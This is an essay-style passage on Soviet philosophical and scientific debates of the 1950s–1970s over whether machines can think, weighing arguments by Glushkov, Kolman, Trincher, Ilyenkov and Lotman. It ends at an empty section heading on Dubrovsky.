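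Soviet researchers had some early evidence that machines could learn from examples. The CIA's survey describes an experiment by Mark Aizerman of the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, who used five digits, each written in 160 different ways. The machine saw 40 samples of each digit with the right answers and then had to identify the other 120. With one learning method, it got 83 to 89 per cent right. With a second, it needed only ten training samples of each digit to identify all the rest correctly, though its score fell to 85 per cent when Aizerman used all ten digits. Recognising digits is a long way from thinking, but the machine learned to do it without being told how one digit differs from another.

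### How a program can know more than its author

At the conference, the neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin objected that a machine can only solve problems people assign to it, using methods people put into it. Glushkov and the control engineer A. A. Feldbaum answered that some machines already set themselves a series of smaller problems while solving a complicated one, and solved those too.

Glushkov compared programming to teaching. By Semkov's account, he argued that a person who can teach a machine to do something cannot necessarily do it unaided. The machine can establish facts that its maker did not know, and he saw this possibility even in the simplest programs that use a conditional jump, an instruction that makes the next step depend on the last result. Suppose a programmer programs a machine to test the whole numbers above a million in order, moving on whenever it finds a divisor and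 stopping when it finds none. The machine will stop at 1,000,003, the first prime number above a million, which the programmer did not need to know to write the instructions. Glushkov thought that the scope for such independence would grow in quantity and quality as programs became more complex.

Glushkov's favourite examples came from planning. Engineers laying out a railway must weigh the cost of moving earth against the cost of running trains up steeper slopes. At the central institute for transport construction, planning a thousand kilometres of line took a large staff many months, and they could compare only some of the possible profiles. In 1961 Glushkov's computer centre and the institute wrote a program for the task. The Kiev computer found the cheapest profile in two hours, and its routes cost on average 10 per cent less than the engineers' own. Over a thousand kilometres this saved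 ten million roubles, more than the state had spent on the computer centre since it was founded.

The railway program clearly outdid the people who wrote it, but only at searching. People had chosen the lowest total cost as the goal. Anokhin's objection was partly about who makes such choices, and the program does not answer it. In the foreword to their 1968 collection, Berg and colleagues likewise argued that machines do intellectual work only because people built them for a specific purpose. They held that this was true even when a machine writes its own program, rejects a badly posed problem or builds an improved copy of itself.

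One of the two other cases Glushkov had in mind was science. He expected computers to prove new theorems and construct new physical theories, and hoped that they would soon help develop the foundations of mathematics and natural science as well as do the calculations. In 1962 this work was only beginning, though he called some of the results encouraging. Proof suits his argument because a proof transforms words by stated rules, and anyone can check the result without asking whether the machine understood it. The difficult part is choosing a theorem worth proving and finding a route to it among a huge number of possible steps, and a program that can do this does more than follow its author's reasoning faster.

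Glushkov's other case was evolution. He suggested giving a machine the basic laws of heredity, mutation and natural selection and letting it run through all the stages of evolution, "on a purely informational plane", to any level of consciousness, however high. His computer centre had tried this on a limited scale, and Semkov reported "very interesting results" without saying what they were. If it succeeded, nobody would have designed the mind that emerged or chosen its particular aims, so this is a much better reply to Anokhin than the railway. But selection favours intelligence only where the environment rewards it, so the programmers would have to supply a rich enough world along with the laws of heredity. Kolmogorov's warning about large numbers also applies, because the machine might have to try more variants than any computer could get through.

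By the early 1960s, some Soviet scientists thought machines had to surpass the brain. They argued that the brain's memory and speed had developed slowly under natural selection, and that modern economies and weapons were beginning to require more than it could provide. Keldysh, who in 1952 had called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd", now advised engineers to copy nature creatively, choosing techniques that gave better results than nature's own.

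### The charge of geocentrism

Glushkov's critics could accept all this and still deny that a machine thinks, by arguing that only living matter can. One of them, M. N. Andryushchenko, had argued that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own and that consciousness is a product of highly organised organic matter. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in replied to him in 1960 in a journal for university philosophers. An American translation of their reply appeared in 1961 as *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*.

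They began with the two charges that Soviet philosophers usually brought against the idea of thinking machines. They rejected the charge that it was idealist because a machine is a material object, so if it thought, thought would still depend on matter. They also rejected the charge that it was mechanistic. Marxists held that life arose from lifeless matter as its organisation grew more complex, and nobody accused chemists who tried to create life of reducing it to chemistry. They asked why increasing complexity in automatic machines could not likewise produce a new quality analogous to thinking.

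Borshchev and colleagues argued that although consciousness on Earth arose only after life and on the basis of it, this may not be the only possible route. To assume otherwise, they wrote, was the "geocentricity" that Engels had derided. They thought that in an age of space travel people should be ready to meet conscious systems with no organic basis. Kolmogorov made a similar argument from space travel the following year. Some authors at the Kazan Aviation Institute also came to deny that consciousness can develop only in a brain.

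This argument removes an objection to thinking machines but gives no positive reason to expect them. We know of only one case of conscious life, so we cannot tell which of its features are essential. Carbon chemistry may or may not be as incidental to thought as the Earth's position is to astronomy.

Borshchev and colleagues did more to answer the claim that machines have no aims. They borrowed a definition from the philosopher V. P. Tugarinov, by which people have an aim when they picture the result of an action before they act. Then they described a machine that would satisfy it. People would give the machine a general algorithm, artificial sense organs and a store of human knowledge written in a formal language. The machine would use these to construct possible programs for its own behaviour, compare them by a general criterion, such as preserving its own structure, and choose the best.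 Choosing a program would count as setting a goal, and running it would count as pursuing that goal. People would still have supplied the criterion, but Tugarinov's definition does not depend on where an aim comes from.

Andryushchenko replied in the same issue and made one clearly valid objection, that Borshchev and colleagues had shifted between claiming that a machine could think and claiming that it could have a quality "analogous" to consciousness. Andryushchenko did not dispute the second claim. Against the first, Andryushchenko argued that not every increase in quantity brings a qualitative leap, and that an engineer who adds more valves remains within physics. A computer keeps best when isolated, but a living thing must exchange matter with its surroundings or die. Andryushchenko held that a living thing's needs, and eventually its thinking, grow out of this exchange.

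The two sides were closer than their language suggests, since both accepted that people might make a mind if they made it from something like living matter. Andryushchenko expected "great victories" from organic synthesis, which might one day produce something with a mind. Berg and colleagues allowed that science might grow artificial organisms with some mental life, but saw no point in calling them machines.

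### Lyapunov and Amosov

Some scientists who studied living things gave the material a larger role than Glushkov did. At the 1962 conference, Lyapunov defined life as a highly stable state of matter that preserves itself by using information coded in the states of individual molecules. His example was the gene. The cell translates a message from the language of DNA into the language of amino acids, a process he considered inherently cybernetic. By this definition, a relay machine could not be alive no matter how it behaved, because its information is not in molecules. Kolmogorov, however, told the same audience that a sufficiently complete model of a living being is a living being.

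Lyapunov did not extend the restriction to thought. He considered the search for algorithms of thinking one of the most important parts of cybernetic theory, and he and the mathematician S. V. Yablonsky drew up a table of problems to show that the same laws of control apply in biology, economics, technology and linguistics. Sobolev helped Lyapunov present cybernetics to other scientists. *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (Cybernetics and Natural Science) (Sobolev and Lyapunov, 1959) presented the subject to Czech readers four years after the two men had signed the statement that machines would never replace the brain.

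Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon in Kiev, wanted to model the whole person. In *Modelling of Complex Systems* (1968), he treated cells, organisms and societies as systems of one general type. He described cognition as the building of models, so that knowing something means having a working model of it that can be used to predict what it will do. He proposed modelling such systems on computers and using the models to improve medicine, psychology and the running of the economy.

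Holland (1969), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, summarised an article on artificial intelligence by "the leading Soviet researcher on medical cybernetics", almost certainly Amosov. The researcher thought large-scale artificial intelligence was only a matter of time, but that to come near human intelligence it would have to be a personality, with programs for consciousness and imagination, and not a mere automaton. Glushkov thought mental work could be automated piece by piece, starting with whatever had clear rules. If Amosov was right, a machine built this way might plan railways and prove theorems but still lack human-like intelligence. The difference matters in practice because a planning program has no wishes that could conflict with those of its users, whereas a machine with a personality presumably would have some.

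### Cleverer than a person but not than humanity

Glushkov believed that machines could be cleverer than one person, or even a group, but not than human society as a whole. Pikhorovich and Samarsky (2022), in *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov*, quote his reasons from "Thinking and Cybernetics": machines will always be creations of human genius, and humanity's collective mind must always include whatever people have created to strengthen their own intellect. Humanity therefore has whatever cleverness a machine has, along with everything else it knows.

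This claim is weak because it is true by definition. If every machine counts as part of humanity's mind, no machine could surpass humanity, so the claim gives no information about what machines will be able to do. The more interesting comparison is between machines and all the people in the world working without them. Glushkov had already said that no number of people could plan the Soviet economy well without computers.

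Glushkov's second reason was that, as long as human society exists, machines will be only tools with which people increase their power over nature. He thought it quite conceivable that machines and programs would set tasks for themselves and for one another, but that people would always decide the most general tasks, such as how to transform nature and develop society. In Pikhorovich's summary, the computer strengthens the brain as a hammer strengthens the hand or a microscope the eye.

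According to the CIA's report, the basis for this "always" is that people created machines for their own use, and not the reverse. But creating machines does not guarantee that people will stay in charge of them, and Glushkov's own comparison with teaching counts against him. A pupil who can outdo the teacher at finding proofs might also become better at choosing what to prove, and eventually at judging what society should aim for. People could still keep the final decision for themselves, but that would be a political choice, and Glushkov presented it as a certainty.

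Glushkov was proud of his caution about forecasts. In the late 1950s, after the first successes with machine translation, many scientists predicted that within five years computers would translate better than professionals. He later said that his reading in philosophy had saved him from such mistakes. Yet Pikhorovich and Samarsky credit him with an extremely bold idea, "informational immortality", in which a computer could record anyone's consciousness, which would go on functioning there after the person's death.

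Pikhorovich and Samarsky consider this naive because it treats consciousness as a function of a single brain and ignores the society that forms it. But it follows fairly directly from Glushkov's premises. If a mind is a set of rules for transforming information, a machine that follows the same rules will do whatever that mind does. A bigger problem is Glushkov's concession that the brain may follow infinitely many rules. A model with enough of the essential ones might think as people in general do, but to reproduce a particular person, it would also need the rules that distinguish that person from others. Even a perfect record would not settle whether the dead person had survived or only been copied.

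The astronomer Iosif Shklovsky considered the same prospect on a much longer timescale. In *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), the English version of his popular book, expanded by the American astronomer Carl Sagan, he suggested that a civilisation might in time create artificial intelligent beings more advanced and much longer-lived than their makers. The subject was also relevant to a September 1971 conference at the Byurakan observatory in Armenia, where Soviet and American scientists discussed contact with other civilisations. If artificial beings can succeed biological ones, Glushkov's guarantee no longer holds, because he could count machines as part of humanity's collective mind only while humanity existed.

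## The objection that a machine is only a tool of a lower order than life

Glushkov expected machines to remain tools because people would keep the most general tasks for themselves. Ernst Kolman, the philosopher who had vouched for cybernetics in 1954, thought the reason lay in what a machine is. He held that a computer belongs to a lower level of matter than a living thing, and that better performance cannot raise it. He argued this in his answer to Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life", which Berg and colleagues included in their 1968 collection. (He must have written or revised this version late, since he mentions Wiener's death in 1964 and retells Wiener's warning about the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that ran amok.)

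The American translators called Kolman's piece "Once More on a Sense of Size". "Sense of size" almost certainly translates *chuvstvo mery*, the ordinary Russian phrase for a sense of proportion, which Kolman thought clever people had lost. He may also have intended a pun, because *mera* is the Russian word for Hegel's "measure", the range within which a thing can grow or shrink and remain the same kind of thing.

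### A critic who defended cybernetics

Kolman (1956) called it a great error to dismiss cybernetics as a mystification, so he was not reviving the campaign of 1953. In *Co je to kybernetika* (What Is Cybernetics?), an abridged Czech version of his first defence of the subject, he remarked that the West would hardly build institutes and hold congresses merely to discredit Pavlov when it had cheaper ways of doing so. He argued that technology had so far extended human hands and was now beginning to extend the brain. In support, he cited Marx's description of machines as organs of the human brain, created by the human hand.

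Kolman insisted on limits to what an analogy can prove. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the laws of electromagnetism partly by comparing the field to an incompressible fluid, without claiming that electricity is a fluid. Kolman wanted people to compare brains with computers in the same way. His example was a toy that a British firm lent to schools. An iron mouse in a box with 25 compartments blundered about for 120 seconds before it found a piece of iron "bacon". On its second run it took the shortest route and arrived in 15 seconds. The firm advertised this as a demonstration of conditioned reflexes. Kolman found it ridiculous to say that the mouse or its controlling machine had formed a reflex or had a memory, but quite reasonable to say that lasting electrical connections had formed in the machine and prevented useless movements.

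Yet he also wrote that there was no better word than "memory" for the part of a computer that stores data. He argued that a machine's memory differs from a person's because it must always work the same way, whereas people who learn even a list of nonsense syllables start to form logical links between them, which changes their pattern of remembering and forgetting. This is a difference in function, and an engineer might remove it by building a store that forms its own links.

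### Laws that appear at a higher level

Kolman's answer to Kolmogorov begins with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French physician who wrote *Man a Machine*. La Mettrie believed that living matter differs from lifeless matter only in being more complex. Kolman called this view progressive for its time and half right. He agreed that nothing happens in a body without physical processes, but under the doctrine of levels, living things also obey biological laws, and the lower processes play a subordinate role. For example, mechanics can describe how a hare's leg moves, but not why the hare runs when it sees a fox.

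Kolman then applied this to cybernetics, which he regarded as a mathematical science. It studies the quantitative side of self-controlling systems, and he counted order and structure as quantitative. It can find the same patterns in bodies, machines and societies because it leaves out their other differences. He thought this was its strength, but that it also tempted people to forget those differences.

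This is a good argument against anyone who infers from a shared pattern of control that a brain and a computer are alike in every respect, because a method that leaves out a difference cannot show that there is none. But Kolman also needed to show that thought depends on something the method leaves out. If thought depends only on order and structure, then by his own account cybernetics can capture it. The doctrine of levels cannot show that thought depends on anything more, because it does not specify which systems have made the leap, and Borshchev and colleagues had already argued that machines might.

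Kolman also accused his opponents of overlooking history. Humans are products of natural evolution and consist of living cells, while machines are products of social labour and consist of valves and transistors. Their histories run on timescales that cannot be compared. He concluded that nobody should erase the line between natural and artificial.

All of this is true, but a thing's origin does not determine what it can do. Tondl used the example of an artificial kidney. We say it has the same properties as a natural one because it can take over the kidney's work during an operation with minimal risk, whatever its shape and construction. Kolman's history is better evidence that the task is hard, since the brain may have evolved a great deal that no designer would know to include.

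### Aims that come from the designer

Kolman agreed with Kolmogorov that it was wrong to define machines so narrowly that they could never reproduce or improve themselves. He blamed such definitions on "narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics" and on vitalists, who believe that a special force separates living from lifeless matter. But he argued that if machines ever had these abilities, it would be only because a designer had thought of them first.

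Kolman extended this argument to the most impressive programs of the day, some of which wrote programs for their own work or put forward scientific hypotheses. He replied that they did so because someone had programmed them to. He concluded that no machine sets itself a problem that its constructors did not set. This was accurate for the machines of the 1960s, but later machines have made the claim harder to defend.

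The argument is hard to defeat because, whatever a machine does, one can always reply that somebody built it to be capable of doing it. Since no behaviour could count against the argument, it cannot help us predict how a machine will behave. Moreover, as Glushkov had pointed out, a designer who gives a machine the ability to produce a result may not know the result.

If a designer who supplies an ability thereby owns its results, then children's aims belong to their parents and teachers. Kolman could answer that human abilities ultimately come from evolution and society, which nobody designed. But then an aim is one's own because nobody intended it, and a machine's aims could also meet that condition. Kolmogorov had described how purposes arise without a designer, and Glushkov hoped to reproduce that process in a computer.

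Kolman had another reason for calling machines tools. He wrote that automata, however highly organised, will "execute physical actions only", and that a human must interpret those actions before they amount to ideas. A calculator, for example, turns its wheels until certain marks appear, but only a person reads them as the sum of two numbers.

This is plausible for a machine that prints its results, but less so for one that acts on them. In his first defence of cybernetics, Kolman had described an automatic pilot, in which a gyroscope detects that the aircraft is tilting and sends a signal that moves the control surfaces to correct it. The signal guides the aircraft whether or not anyone reads it. Kolman could reply that this is only one physical event causing another, but the same is true of a nerve impulse that makes a hand let go of a hot pan. He would have to explain why a person's nerve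 impulses can amount to thoughts without an outside interpreter while a machine's signals cannot.

### How far a definition may stretch

Kolman rejected unfairly narrow definitions of "machine", but he also rejected definitions broad enough to include people, because he held that a definition has to correspond to reality. By stretching definitions, he wrote, one can prove that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs, or that workers and capitalists are the same because both are "producers". One can also call the universe a clock and then ask who the watchmaker is.

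The rule is sound, but Kolmogorov had not broken it. His test of intelligent discussion excludes dogs, chairs and the computers of the day, so it does not join things by a trivial likeness. A system might conceivably pass the test without thinking, but Kolman would need another argument to show this.

Kolman's own definition of life is a bigger problem for his argument. He saw "a grain of truth" in the complaint that Engels had tied life too closely to proteins, and proposed to define life by its functions: taking in and breaking down matter, growing, reproducing and, above all, regulating the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He expected devices to model these functions one day, but denied that they would then be alive. By his definition, however, a device that actually carried out these functions would be alive, so his denial holds only for devices that merely represent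 them.

The distinction between representing a process and carrying it out is real, since a computer model of digestion digests nothing. But a machine that correctly models the addition of two and three has added them. Much of the dispute about thinking machines is over whether thought is more like digestion or addition, a question Kolman did not address.

He rejected Kolmogorov's complaint that nobody had defined thought exactly. He replied that psychology and philosophy had long had definitions, such as "an indirect, abstract and generalized reflection of objective reality", even if they needed improvement. Tondl found that the same definition distinguishes thought at least roughly from sensation and perception but leaves "reflection" undefined. He suggested that information theory might help make the term precise. Until someone does so, we cannot use the definition to decide whether a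 machine's processing of information is a kind of reflection.

### From thinking mould to thinking matter

Kolmogorov, who had imagined a thinking mould, thought it naive to expect alien beings to look like us. Kolman agreed, and thought it equally naive to expect them to have thoughts, emotions and a sense of beauty like ours. Creatures living entirely in water in Andromeda might have no geometry of measurement and not even our arithmetic. The astronomer Laplace had supposedly proposed signalling to Martians by lighting up Pythagoras's theorem on the plains of Siberia, but such creatures would not understand it. Scholars could hope to decipher Mayan writing only because the Maya had lived in a world like ours.

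In the version that Berg and colleagues printed, Kolman also argued that people who attribute a mind like ours to completely alien beings have as little evidence as someone who believes that opposite electric charges attract out of love. He said that, to be consistent, they must accept panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter has a mind, and so deny that there was ever a leap from lifeless to living matter.

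This conclusion does not follow, because anyone who attributes minds to things by what they do has a reason not to attribute them to electric charges, which neither learn nor answer questions. Kolman's warning applies to people who attribute minds without any test. In this respect he had a point about the mould, because the exact language that Kolmogorov wanted for describing its inner life did not yet exist. But Lenin, whom Kolman quoted in his own support, had supposed that something akin to sensation lies in the foundation of all matter, which is closer to panpsychism than anything in Kolmogorov's lecture.

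### What Kolman conceded

Kolman believed that people cannot formally describe a huge area of the brain's activity, and therefore cannot transfer it to machines. He did not dispute that one could legitimately assume this limit was temporary, and that science might one day describe sensation, emotion, will and temperament formally, leaving no fundamental obstacle to reproducing them. He asked only that people remember that this was an assumption and far from reality.

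This concession weakens his case considerably. A better description of the higher level of matter should not help machines if they are confined to a lower one. If such a description might be enough, the obstacle is our ignorance, and he cannot conclude that machines will never overcome it. He may also have asked for too much, because a machine can sometimes acquire an ability without a formal description of it. Aizerman's machine had learned to recognise digits from samples alone.

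He also considered devices that use proteins or living cells instead of valves and transistors. "Let us assume this," he wrote, but he argued that such devices would work on a living basis and so differ fundamentally from computers. For the time being, he regarded them as a dream. His reply is consistent with his claim about computers, but it leaves open the possibility that people could make an artificial mind from the right material. He still had to explain what living matter has that transistors lack, and why thinking requires it.

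### Trincher on wear and repair

The biologist Karl Trincher proposed an answer in the same collection. He started from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, cannot fall in an isolated system. He argued that a machine loses a little of its structure each time it runs, so its own operation causes it to fail. Its surroundings may contain spare materials, but not the instructions for using them. The parts that hold its program begin to decay with the first cycle, and a disordered environment contains no copy to replace it.

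Trincher observed that a cell operates at a temperature at which its structure constantly falls apart, so it survives only by rebuilding itself all the time. Like Andryushchenko, he stressed that a machine, unlike an organism, can safely stand idle. Living things as a whole even become more complex over generations. From this he derived a "thermodynamic prohibition", which holds that nobody can build a machine from lifeless matter that works at the melting point of its own structure.

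Idle machines and idle organisms do differ, but the prohibition is not a law of thermodynamics. Trincher was wrong to claim that the exchange of matter in living things contradicts the second law. Organisms are not isolated. They take in food or light and give off heat and waste, and the law requires only that the combined entropy of an organism and its surroundings does not fall. Water likewise becomes more ordered when it freezes, while total entropy rises. A kilogram of water turning to ice at 0 °C loses about 1,220 joules per kelvin of entropy, but the heat it gives off adds about 1,270 joules per kelvin to surroundings at −10 °C.

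Trincher thought that only life could defy the second law of thermodynamics, but the French writer Albert Ducrocq thought that a machine had done so. In the collection that Berg and colleagues edited, he described an electronic fox with five senses, including hearing through a microphone and sight through a pair of photocells. Its circuits gradually organised themselves to match its surroundings. Ducrocq concluded that the fox had lowered the total entropy of an isolated system and that physicists would have to give up the second law. But he had ignored the fox's electrical power supply. Neither living things nor machines need to break the second law to become more organised.

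Trincher also compared a single machine with the whole living world. A single animal wears out too, but life continues because animals reproduce before they die. The fair comparison is with a population of machines that repair and replace one another. No such population existed, and people did the repairs, but this reflected the technology of the time. Tondl had already pointed to work by John von Neumann and Claude Shannon on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. The simplest method is to keep spare copies. If a machine stores three copies of an instruction, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The machine can then correct a bad copy from the other two, so it does not have to find its instructions in the environment.

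Evolution can also explain how life becomes more complex without breaking any physical law. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin describes it as trial and error. Living things produce many copies of themselves with small random variations, and natural selection preserves the useful ones. In this way information about the environment does enter the design of organisms, though no individual organism extracts it.

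Trincher held that life cannot come from the lifeless matter we know, which made it hard to explain how life began. He therefore supposed that life and lifeless matter had both developed from an earlier kind of matter more than four billion years ago. He also weakened his claim by describing two ways to assemble a living cell from its components, one frozen and one dry, which he considered possible in theory but hopeless in practice.

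Even if Trincher was right about life, his argument does little to support Kolman's view of thought. Trincher held that exchange of matter is the only function of an organism that machines cannot imitate. He thought they could imitate all the others, including intellectual ones, as accurately as one likes, and often perform them faster and for longer.

### Machines that think in their own way

The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky raised a different doubt when they answered Kolmogorov early in 1962 in *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, the magazine that had published his lecture. Since he had not explained what he meant by a fully fledged living being, they defined it as one that cries for no known reason at the age of one, asks wise and senseless questions a few years later, and sometimes washes its neck without a reminder at fifteen. At thirty it drives tractors or plans satellites, and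 in the end it dies. They would accept an artificial being as fully alive if it could spend its whole life in human society on equal terms. The definition is funny, but it avoids Kolmogorov's question, which was about beings that might not resemble us at all.

Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky were more convincing as engineers. A computer can calculate the shape of a metal part to any number of decimal places, but a machine tool can use only the first one or two decimal places of a millimetre, because heat, wear and the bending of the metal make the rest meaningless. To gain one more place, the controlling machine would need knowledge of elasticity, heat treatment and the design of precision parts, and eventually the abilities of a whole team of talented specialists. They concluded that a logical scheme can be complete on paper and still be very far from a working device.

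They also noticed how vague Kolmogorov became when he described a mathematician at work, writing "apparently" and saying that an idea came "from an unknown source". No engineer could build from such a specification. They compared it to a plan for a perfect food tablet that left the recipe, taste and testing for later and went straight to the machine for making it. Their criticism fairly described the state of knowledge in 1962. But engineers don't necessarily need a full account of human thinking, and the builders of today's language models did not have one.

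Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky saw no need to wait either, unless the goal was a machine that thought as people do. They were sure that "thinking" automata would come, but expected them to think in a completely different way. They argued that as technology advances, its methods resemble those of living things less and less. Aircraft do not fly like birds, ships do not swim like fish, and early attempts to build a locomotive with legs failed. They expected thinking machines to follow the same pattern, because the brain's mechanism is poorly suited to engineering and a machine of another design would do the brain's work better.

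Tondl found this persuasive and added that the first stone hammer had resembled a clenched fist far more than a modern rolling mill does. But he saw that the two positions were compatible, because Kolmogorov was talking about what a system does and his critics about what it is made of and how it works. A machine can do more and more of what we call thinking while its inner workings become less like ours. So the engineers' argument doesn't support Kolman's view that machines cannot think, though it does count against the hope that we could understand a thinking machine by examining our own thinking.

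Tondl did not think function alone settled the question, because the material does matter in some practical and theoretical contexts. He also was not sure that machines and organisms must keep growing apart, since researchers had begun to discuss chemical and biochemical computers, which might come closer to the brain in both material and function. Kolman had already granted that a device working on a living basis would differ fundamentally from the computers he said could not think.

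## Ilyenkov's objection that thinking is a social activity

Kolman denied that computers could think, because they are made of the wrong kind of matter. Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, cared much less about what a thinking thing was made of. He argued that a person thinks with the help of a brain, while acting among things that other people have made. No brain thinks by itself, whether it is made of nerve cells or transistors. Someone who built a perfect model of a brain would have modelled one organ and still have to supply everything the organ works with.

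Isabel Jacobs's encyclopedia entry *Ilyenkov, Evald* (Filosofia, 2024) describes Ilyenkov as a lover of science fiction who had fought in the battle for Berlin and who clashed with the authorities for most of his career. In 1954 he and a colleague, Valentin Korovikov, argued that philosophy should study how people think, not the most general laws of nature. Their critics accused them of Hegelian idealism, and a year later Moscow University stopped Ilyenkov from teaching. He did not oppose computers and sat on the Council on Cybernetics, but he rejected cybernetics as a theory of the mind.

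### Why a model of the brain would not think

Ilyenkov set out his case in "Machine and Man: Cybernetics and Philosophy" (1966), an essay he wrote with Aleksandr Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. Orthodox philosophers and cyberneticists disagreed about whether anything but a brain could carry out thought, but both took it to be a process inside the head. Ilyenkov and his co-authors rejected that assumption. They called thinking a function of the "body of civilisation", which consists of people together with the things they have made for one another. All people share this function, and each person exercises it individually. Spivakov (2021), in *Intelligent Mold, Sprawled on the Rocks of Distant Planets*, quotes their verdict that an isolated brain thinks no more than a telegraph pole or Kolmogorov's mould on the stones of a distant planet.

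Ilyenkov thought that thinking begins as an ability to act according to the form of things outside one's own body. A spoon, for example, has its shape because of a way of eating that people worked out long before any particular child was born. A child who learns to use it has to move a hand as the spoon and the adults require, rather than as the hand would move on its own. Ilyenkov saw arithmetic and law as more elaborate cases of the same ability. In *Dialectical Logic* (1974), he compared thinking to walking, which we do with our legs but cannot find by dissecting a leg.

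Much of this came from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), who held that each higher mental ability appears first between people and only later within the child. When an infant reaches for a toy and can't grasp it, the mother takes the reach as a request and hands the toy over. In time the infant learns to mean the reach as a request, and the reaching becomes pointing.

Ilyenkov therefore did not need Kolman's qualitative leap, and he set no limit on what a thinking being could be made of. In *On Idols and Ideals* (1968), a book for general readers, he allowed that minds elsewhere in the universe might look like an octopus, an ocean or even a mould. This is consistent with the remark in the 1966 essay, because a mould alone on its stones has no civilisation to take part in, but moulds that worked on their planet together might have one.

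Ilyenkov's ally Feliks Mikhailov used a similar argument against the surgeon Nikolai Amosov, who thought that people could build a thinking system "out of other elements". Amosov thought organisms and machines differed only in complexity. Mikhailov replied that Descartes had held this view three hundred years earlier, but its age does not make it false. The better reply was that Amosov had looked for thought in the brain's programs without asking how those programs got there.

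Ilyenkov, Arsenyev and Davydov also saw two ways to build a machine that did think. Engineers could create a whole civilisation of machines, which would compete with the human one. Or they could build a single machine with every organ that lets a living person take part in human culture, including the organs of sexual love. They dismissed the second plan as pointless, since people can already produce thinking bodies.

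Neither plan is impossible on their account. Although the first is enormous and the second redundant, an engineer might have reasons to attempt either. They also overlooked an easier plan, in which a machine takes part in human civilisation without having a human body. Spivakov objects that they expected technology to imitate living bodies, which complicated machines seldom do. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky had made the same point about aircraft and birds. Ilyenkov would have had to show which organs a being needs to take part in culture to rule out the easier plan. His own experience with deaf-blind pupils suggested that a person could take part without working eyes or ears, which are among the most important organs for doing so.

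Cyberneticists soon used Ilyenkov's premise to argue against him. Chukhrov (2020), in *The philosophical disability of reason*, describes how Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul argued in a 1979 book that if society forms consciousness, then consciousness is the product of a system, and cybernetics is the study of systems. On this argument, someone who can model a society can also model the minds it forms. Chukhrov answers that Pushkin still located consciousness in the brain and treated social life as an extension of it. That may be true of Pushkin, but the argument doesn't depend on consciousness being in the brain. If thinking takes place in a network of people and tools, a machine might be able to take part in it.

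Ilyenkov had even less to offer on whether anything could surpass human thought. His "Cosmology of the Spirit", written in the mid-1950s and first printed in 1988, is a fantasy in which thinking beings destroy themselves to rekindle a dying universe. In it he refused to assume any form of matter more highly organised than the thinking brain, on the grounds that this would make philosophy impossible. That might make a philosopher dislike the idea, but it is no reason to think it false.

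### Contradictions and the Black Box

Ilyenkov also argued that real thinking starts when the thinker meets a contradiction and has to rebuild the scheme that led to it. A consistent formal system cannot do this, because a single contradiction would let it prove any statement. Suppose the system comes to contain both a statement *P* and its denial. From *P* it can derive "*P* or *Q*", where *Q* is any statement. Since it also contains not-*P*, it can then derive *Q*. A designer must therefore keep contradictions out or make the machine stop when it finds one.

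He took his model of the alternative from Marx's *Capital*. If goods exchange at their full value, nobody should end up with more value than they started with, yet capitalists as a class regularly do. An economist could remove the contradiction by dropping either statement. Marx kept both and looked for a commodity whose use creates more value than it costs, which he found in the worker's ability to work. The procedure doesn't depend on accepting Marx's economics, since scientists often resolve a conflict between two well-supported claims by finding something that neither mentioned.

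"The Mystery of the Black Box", a satire in *On Idols and Ideals*, is about machines that cannot do this. Adam Adamich runs a laboratory for building a Thinking Machine Cleverer than Man, and a society of devices develops inside his machine, among them a brain on spider's legs. One device, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on the planet. Its program requires it to keep improving, but space is silent and there is nothing left to hear. The machines revere the Black Box, which never suffers from such conflicts. According to the Filosofia entry, it stays silent when it receives two inconsistent inputs. The machines resolve to think as the Black Box does, but it turns out to be empty. According to the laboratory's records, an overloaded valve was to blame, but the inventor insists that for a moment something like the light of reason flashed in the machine's eyes.

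(Ilyenkov kept up this kind of mockery. In a satire of 1978 a doctor of unspecified sciences combines *kinologiya*, the study of dogs, with *kino*, the cinema, to found a universal theory. The doctor hopes for help from an academician whose name is a distortion of Glushkov's.)

As a claim about machines, the argument has a gap. The derivation of *Q* works in classical logic, but other logics block it. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published one in 1948, intended for discussions in which people contradict one another without thereby proving everything. More importantly, a computer can work consistently on inconsistent material. It can store "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off" in separate places and look for a faulty sensor. It can also test whether adding a distinction would remove the conflict, and find that there are two lamps. This is a very small version of what Marx did.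 Few programs of the 1960s could have introduced the second lamp, but that was a limit of those programs and does not follow from consistency.

Today's language models don't behave like the Black Box either, since they usually answer a user who gives them contradictory instructions. Sometimes they point out the conflict and suggest a distinction that resolves it, and sometimes they miss it, as people do.

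Chukhrov defends a stronger version, in which an algorithm can only solve or neutralise a paradox, while thought carries it further. Solving a paradox is hard to tell apart from carrying it further, since Marx presumably meant to solve his own paradox. Chukhrov also reports Ilyenkov's view that if thought has any function, it is to surpass that function. By this standard, a machine fails as soon as anyone can say what it does, and a person would also fail if we came to understand their thinking.

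Yuri Lotman, who taught literature at Tartu in Soviet Estonia and studied cultures as systems of signs, gave a more practical account of where new thoughts come from. In "Culture as Collective Intellect and the Problems of Artificial Intelligence" (1977), he wrote that a thinking device must store messages, transform them correctly by rules, and produce new ones that the rules would not have yielded. To produce new messages, it needs at least two languages that, like words and pictures, do not translate exactly into each other, so that a translator has to choose and may come up with something new. Lotman found this arrangement in the two halves of the brain and in culture, which he regarded as a collective mind with its own memory.

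Like Ilyenkov, Lotman thought that no mind could start working without other minds around it. But he treated culture as a second example of intelligence, which people could compare with the individual mind when they tried to build an artificial one. An engineer could try to meet his requirement that a thinking device have two languages, but this would not be enough. Most bad translations are useless, so the device would also need a way to recognise the few worth keeping.

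### Dubrovsky and information in the brain

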